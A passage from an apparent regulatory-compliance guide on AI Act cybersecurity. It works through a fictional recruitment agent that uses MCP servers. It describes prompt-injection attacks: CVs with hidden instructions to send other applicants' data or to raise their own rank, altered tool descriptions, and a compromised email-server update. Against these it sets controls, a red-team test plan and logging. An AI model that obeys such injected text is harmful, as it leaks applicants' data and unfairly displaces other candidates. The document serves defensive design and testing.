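Two related documents are further along than prEN 18282. ISO/IEC 27090, international guidance on AI cybersecurity, reached its final draft in March 2026. Nannini and colleagues write that it covers prompt injection and privilege escalation through chains of tools, but contains no testable requirements and creates no presumption of compliance with Article 15. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2026) is a published European standard, but it has a different legal basis from prEN 18282. In April, Nannini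 and colleagues found no published guide mapping the three documents to one another, so a provider that already follows one of the other two has to work out for itself how much of that work will count towards prEN 18282.

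## Meeting the requirements: a recruitment agent worked through

A provider can start work on Article 15 before the standard is final, because the draft already lists the steps in order and published security guidance supplies the controls. The example below is fictional, including the companies and every number in the test plan.

A software company sells employers an agent that ranks job applicants. For each vacancy, the agent scores the applications and proposes a shortlist of ten. After a recruiter has confirmed the list, it invites the candidates and books interviews. It uses three MCP servers:

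| Server | Author | Where it runs | What the agent needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | The provider | The provider's machines | Read an application, save a score |
| Email | Volunteers, as an open-source community project | The provider's machines | Send an interview invitation |
| Calendar | A commercial supplier | The supplier's machines | Find a free time, book an interview |

Ranking applicants is a high-risk use under the AI Act. Nannini and colleagues, who describe a similar agent, add that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has its own rules on automated decisions. The software company is the provider, and each employer is a deployer. For recruitment systems, the provider carries out the AI Act's conformity assessment without an outside body. It still needs evidence that would satisfy an outsider, because a national authority can demand to see the file.

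### Circumstances and assets

Under the CEN-CENELEC draft, the provider first establishes how the system operates and what needs protection. Anyone can apply for a job, so strangers write most of what this agent reads. The assets include the applications, scores, access tokens and logs. Tool descriptions are also assets because they influence the model just as the provider's own instructions do.

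The next step is an inventory. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends listing every deployed agent and tool with its version, patch history and known security concerns. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose contributors include Anthropic, Google and IBM staff, also recommends recording each server's owner and purpose.

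The email server needs the most attention. The NSA warns that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers, and it advises organisations to apply their strictest code review to MCP projects. The volunteers who maintain the email server have no obligation to give the provider documents, so the provider reviews the code itself, builds the server from a pinned version, and names an employee to repair it if the volunteers stop maintaining it.

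The NSA also prefers local servers for private data. The provider uses them for applications and email but can't for the calendar, so it sends the calendar supplier only the interviewers' names, a time and a reference number. This keeps the applicants' details out of that service.

### Vulnerabilities and threats

The main AI-specific vulnerability is that the model may treat an applicant's text as an instruction. Conventional vulnerabilities include flaws in the email server's code and tokens with broad scopes. The provider should keep both kinds in one list because an attack can combine them.

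Published guidance sorts the threats in different ways. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes software security guidance, has a list of ten MCP risks that is still in beta. The table shows where each scheme would place a hostile application file:

| Guidance | How it sorts threats | Place of a hostile application file |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Twelve categories, and three tiers by how specific a threat is to MCP | Resource content poisoning |
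| OWASP | Ten main risks | Prompt injection via contextual payloads |
| Shen and colleagues | 38 threats in five groups, by the kind of remedy | Prompt injection and boundary breaking |
| Errico and colleagues | Three kinds of adversary | Content injection |
| NSA | Weaknesses in design and practice, with examples | Poisoned output that a later step treats as an instruction |

The official Model Context Protocol guidance concentrates on authorisation and local servers, so it helps more with tokens than with hostile CVs.

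The grouping by remedy is the most useful for planning, because each group corresponds to a kind of engineering work. The Coalition for Secure AI instead lists seven threats specific to MCP, eight known threats that MCP changes, and 19 conventional ones. These add up to 34, though it puts the total at almost forty in its summary. These three categories do not match the legal division between AI-specific and conventional security. For example, the Coalition counts unauthorised servers as specific to MCP, but a company could have the same problem with software that contains no AI.

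These schemes mostly sort attacks by how the attacker gets in. Neither OWASP's ten risks nor the Coalition's twelve categories includes a separate entry for a manipulated answer. A provider that used either as its only checklist could protect applicants' data and still overlook manipulation of their ranking.

### Risk one: a file that asks for other applicants' data

An applicant could hide instructions in a CV telling the agent to send them everyone else's applications. If the agent had a general tool for reading files and another for sending email, it could do this using only calls it was permitted to make.

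The email tool has to limit the content of messages as well as their recipients. Letting the agent write only to people in the applications database would not stop this attack, because the attacker has applied for the job and is in the database. The provider therefore changes the tool so that it accepts only an application number and an interview time. The server looks up the address and fills in a fixed template. A manipulated agent could still send an unwanted invitation, but it could not attach another person's CV.

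The calendar tool needs the same treatment, because a free-text notes field could carry stolen data to the supplier. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends such single-purpose tools, giving the example of a tool that runs one prepared database query instead of any query the model writes.

The provider also limits what the model can read. Ordinary software goes through the applications and gives the model one file at a time, and the model has no tool for opening others. If a malicious file takes control of the model, the model has no other applicant's data to send.

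### Risk two: a file that asks for a higher rank

The same applicant could instead tell the agent to raise their score. The agent needs permission to read the file and produce a score, so neither permission can be removed. Because the shortlist has only ten places, the raised score harms the applicant it pushes down to eleventh, who will probably never find out.

Processing each file separately limits the damage a hostile file can do. The model reads each one in a fresh context together with the job criteria. It returns a score for each criterion, with the passage that supports it, and ordinary code adds up the scores and sorts the applicants. A hostile file can still inflate its own score, but it can't lower another applicant's or change the criteria for the next file. OWASP warns that information from one task can reach another through a shared context, and Shen and colleagues recommend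 isolating contexts in the host. However, the model never compares two applicants directly, which may make its scores less consistent.

The provider can also remove hidden text before scoring, as part of the input sanitisation that the Coalition recommends. Visible text is harder to filter because applicants write CVs to persuade, and no clear line separates strong self-promotion from an attempt to instruct the model.

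A recruiter therefore has to review the result before any invitation goes out. Nannini and colleagues argue that checking afterwards may not be enough for irreversible actions, such as sending an email. The recruiter checks each shortlisted applicant's supporting passages against the criteria. The recruiter also reviews the applicants just below the cut-off, whom another applicant's manipulated score would displace, and a random sample of the rest.

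This takes time, which the employer has to provide. Nannini and colleagues cite Fink's warning that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. A recruiter with one minute to approve ten names would be in that position. The Coalition for Secure AI advises against relying on the user alone. It suggests locking the confirmation setting so ordinary users can't switch it off, or having the server itself ask for confirmation.

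### Measures and evidence

Other controls protect the servers and their connections. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends pinning dependencies by hash, keeping a list of software components, and sandboxing servers that access the host machine. It adds that a container alone is not a strong security boundary. The NSA recommends a proxy that restricts outgoing traffic. All three servers also apply the audience check that the Model Context Protocol specification requires.

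OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025) also covers sandboxing and a formal approval process, both relevant to the email server. Its *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development* (2026), written for server developers, requires signed tool definitions, according to Cyber Compliance Watch. The volunteers may never supply signed definitions, so the provider signs the version it has reviewed.

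To detect later changes, the provider could use the wrapper described in Trail of Bits' *Model Context Protocol*. The wrapper records a server's configuration at first use and requires manual approval for updates. It treats the first version as trusted, so the review has to come before the first connection.

The table links the main threats to evidence that an assessor could check:

| Threat | Control | Evidence for an assessor | Remaining risk |
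|---|---|---|---|
| A file asks for other applicants' data | One file at a time; email by fixed template | Tool definitions; results of harmful test calls | A code flaw that bypasses the limit |
| A file raises its author's score | Separate processing; removal of hidden text; human review | Scores with and without planted text; reviewers' corrections | Wording that persuades both the model and the recruiter |
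| An email server update copies messages to a stranger | Reviewed and pinned version; restricted outgoing traffic | Review record and hash; comparison of the mail service's log with the agent's | Harmful code that the reviewer missed |
| The calendar supplier changes a tool description | Client blocks any description that differs from the approved one | A test in which the provider alters a description | New code behind an unchanged description |
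| Someone steals a token | Short-lived tokens with narrow scopes, each for one server | Token settings; a rejected token meant for another server | Misuse before the token expires |
| An attacker exploits a flaw in a server | Checks on every argument; sandbox; prompt patching | Scan results; sandbox settings; patch history | Flaws that nobody has found |

Comparing the agent's email requests with the mail service's records would reveal a hidden recipient, like the one in the postmark-mcp case, because that address would appear only in the mail service's records.

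The provider need not adopt every recommendation. The Coalition also recommends running MCP clients and servers in trusted execution environments, areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't easily inspect. These protect against a dishonest hosting company, but the Coalition acknowledges they do not remove flaws in the code. A small provider could reasonably leave them out and record its reasons in the technical documentation.

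### A test plan with thresholds

Published attack success rates can't replace the provider's own tests. Most of them count harmful tool calls, and a raised score involves none. The provider might plan the following:

| Test | Attempts | What counts as a failure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script replaces the model and sends harmful calls | 500 calls | Another applicant's data leaves the system | 0 |
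| An adaptive attacker writes files to steal data | 50 files for each of 60 vacancies | Another applicant's data leaves the system | 0 of 3,000 |
| Known attacks try to raise a score | 50 files for each of 60 vacancies | The planted text gets a file onto the shortlist | 20 of 3,000 |
| An adaptive attacker tries to raise a score | 3 files for each of 100 new vacancies | At least one file gets onto the shortlist because of planted text | 5 of 100 vacancies |
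| Recruiters review shortlists containing manipulated files | 100 manipulated files | The recruiter confirms the file | 20 of 100 |
| The agent handles ordinary applications | 1,000 files | A filter wrongly flags the file | 10 of 1,000 |

The script test assumes that an attacker already controls the model, so it checks the limits without relying on the model's resistance. Any failure is a programming fault, so zero failures is a fair threshold. The adaptive test for data theft is then meant to find routes that the script's author didn't think of. Even with no failures in 3,000 independent attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.1%.

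In the ranking tests, testers score each file with and without the planted text. They also score the clean version several times, because a model's scores vary between runs and testers could mistake that variation for a successful attack. Twenty failures in 3,000 attempts is 0.67%. If the attempts were independent, the testers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. Attempts on the same vacancy probably aren't independent, so the report should give results for each vacancy as well as the average.

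The adaptive attacker knows the agent's instructions, scoring format and filters, and practises on separate vacancies first. The test has to allow for this practice because a real applicant could rehearse at home on the same language model, even though they can usually apply only once per job and learn little from a rejection.

No law or guidance supplies these numbers. Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose before testing against them. The provider must therefore justify the threshold. A model developer's safety report or an outside tester's results can support that justification, but neither the developer nor the tester can set the threshold for the provider.

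A good justification translates the rate into consequences. An employer with 100 vacancies a year and five manipulated files for each would receive 500 a year. At a 1% success rate, about five would reach a shortlist undeservedly. If recruiters missed a fifth of those, about one would lead to an interview. The real number is probably higher, because a file that gets past the model may also be more likely than average to get past the recruiter.

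If the agent fails, raising the threshold would defeat the purpose of setting it in advance. The provider could instead change the design, for example by having the agent extract qualifications and leaving the scoring to recruiters.

### Documents, logs and incident reports

The technical documentation should link each threat to its control, test result and remaining risk. The employer learns from the instructions for use which servers the agent supports, how much review it needs, and how often attacks succeeded in testing.

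The provider can use logs to check whether the controls work in practice. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends recording the tool the agent chose, the parameters it used and the prompt that led to the call. The NSA also recommends recording the identities involved and, where feasible, hashes of the results. Nannini and colleagues want logs to separate actions that a user started from those the agent started. For this agent, the provider also records the versions of the model, instructions and tool list, and each score before and after human review. If a recruiter discovers a hostile file, the provider can use these records to find the affected vacancies and redo the scoring.

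The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Logs can also become a target if they contain access tokens, which OWASP lists among its risks. The provider should keep tokens out of the logs and store a reference number and a hash for each CV instead of a second copy.

A leak of applicants' data can lead to two reports. Under the GDPR, the employer normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, and the provider must alert the employer without undue delay. If the leak also counts as a serious incident under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider generally has at most 15 days to report it to the market surveillance authority. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Cyber Resilience Act's 24-hour warning probably doesn't apply, because this provider offers the agent only as an online service.

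A manipulated rank is harder to classify. One undeserved interview may not be a serious incident, but a pattern that excluded a protected group could well be. The CEN-CENELEC draft defines a cybersecurity incident much more broadly, including events that could compromise the system even if they don't. A hostile CV that the agent ignored might therefore belong in the provider's incident records without having to be reported.

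### When a change needs a fresh assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts if the provider did not plan for it and it affects compliance or the intended purpose, however few words it alters:

| Change | Planned for? | Fresh assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| The calendar supplier corrects a typo in a tool description | Yes, with a review | No |
| The provider installs a security patch for the email server | Yes, with a repeat of the relevant tests | No, if the server passes |
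| The email tool begins to accept free text | No | Probably, because it removes a limit that the assessment relied on |
| The provider adds a server that searches applicants' social media | No | Almost certainly, because it brings in new personal data and new hostile text |
| The provider replaces the language model | Only if the original plan set conditions for it | Depends on the plan and the full test results |
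| The employer lets the agent reject applicants without review | No | Probably, and the employer may become the provider |

These are judgements, and the Commission's guidance may change some of them. The Commission's Blue Guide, a non-binding handbook on EU product rules, contains a similar test for software. According to Nannini and colleagues, an update creates a new product under that test if three conditions all hold: the update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not anticipate; it changes the hazard or raises the risk; and someone supplies the modified product or starts using it.

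The provider can avoid many fresh assessments by describing in advance the changes it expects and the tests each must pass. It can't plan for "any MCP server", because it would then have no particular risk to assess. The plan also works only if the provider notices every change, including the unannounced ones the NSA warns about.

### Whether an agent that drifts can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently place a high-risk agent with "untraceable behavioral drift" on the EU market. An agent may find new ways to combine its tools or build up memories that change how it acts. If the provider can't detect such changes, the provider can't tell whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment, and so can't show that it meets the requirements on accuracy, human oversight, logging and monitoring.

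The paper calls this the current legal position, which is premature because the high-risk requirements will not apply to recruitment until December 2027. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the word "untraceable". The paper also accepts that choosing tools from a documented list is not a substantial modification if the provider foresaw and tested it, and it recommends keeping dated snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies.

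A fixed, versioned tool list therefore suits the recruitment agent, which has a handful of narrow tools, keeps no memory between applications and uses a fixed model version. Ordinary software determines the order of the work, so the agent can't invent a new procedure. When a tool's description changes, the client blocks the tool and an employee decides what to do.

The list does not reveal every kind of drift. The calendar supplier can change its code without changing the description, and the model's developer may withdraw the version the provider tested. Applicants may also learn new ways to influence the scores while the agent stays the same. To catch these changes, the provider can score a fixed set of test files every month and compare the results with those from the original assessment. It should compare the spread of scores over many runs, because a single different score may be normal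 variation.

This reply is much weaker for a general assistant that finds new servers in a registry and keeps memories for months. Its provider could record every change and still have no assessment of the current agent.
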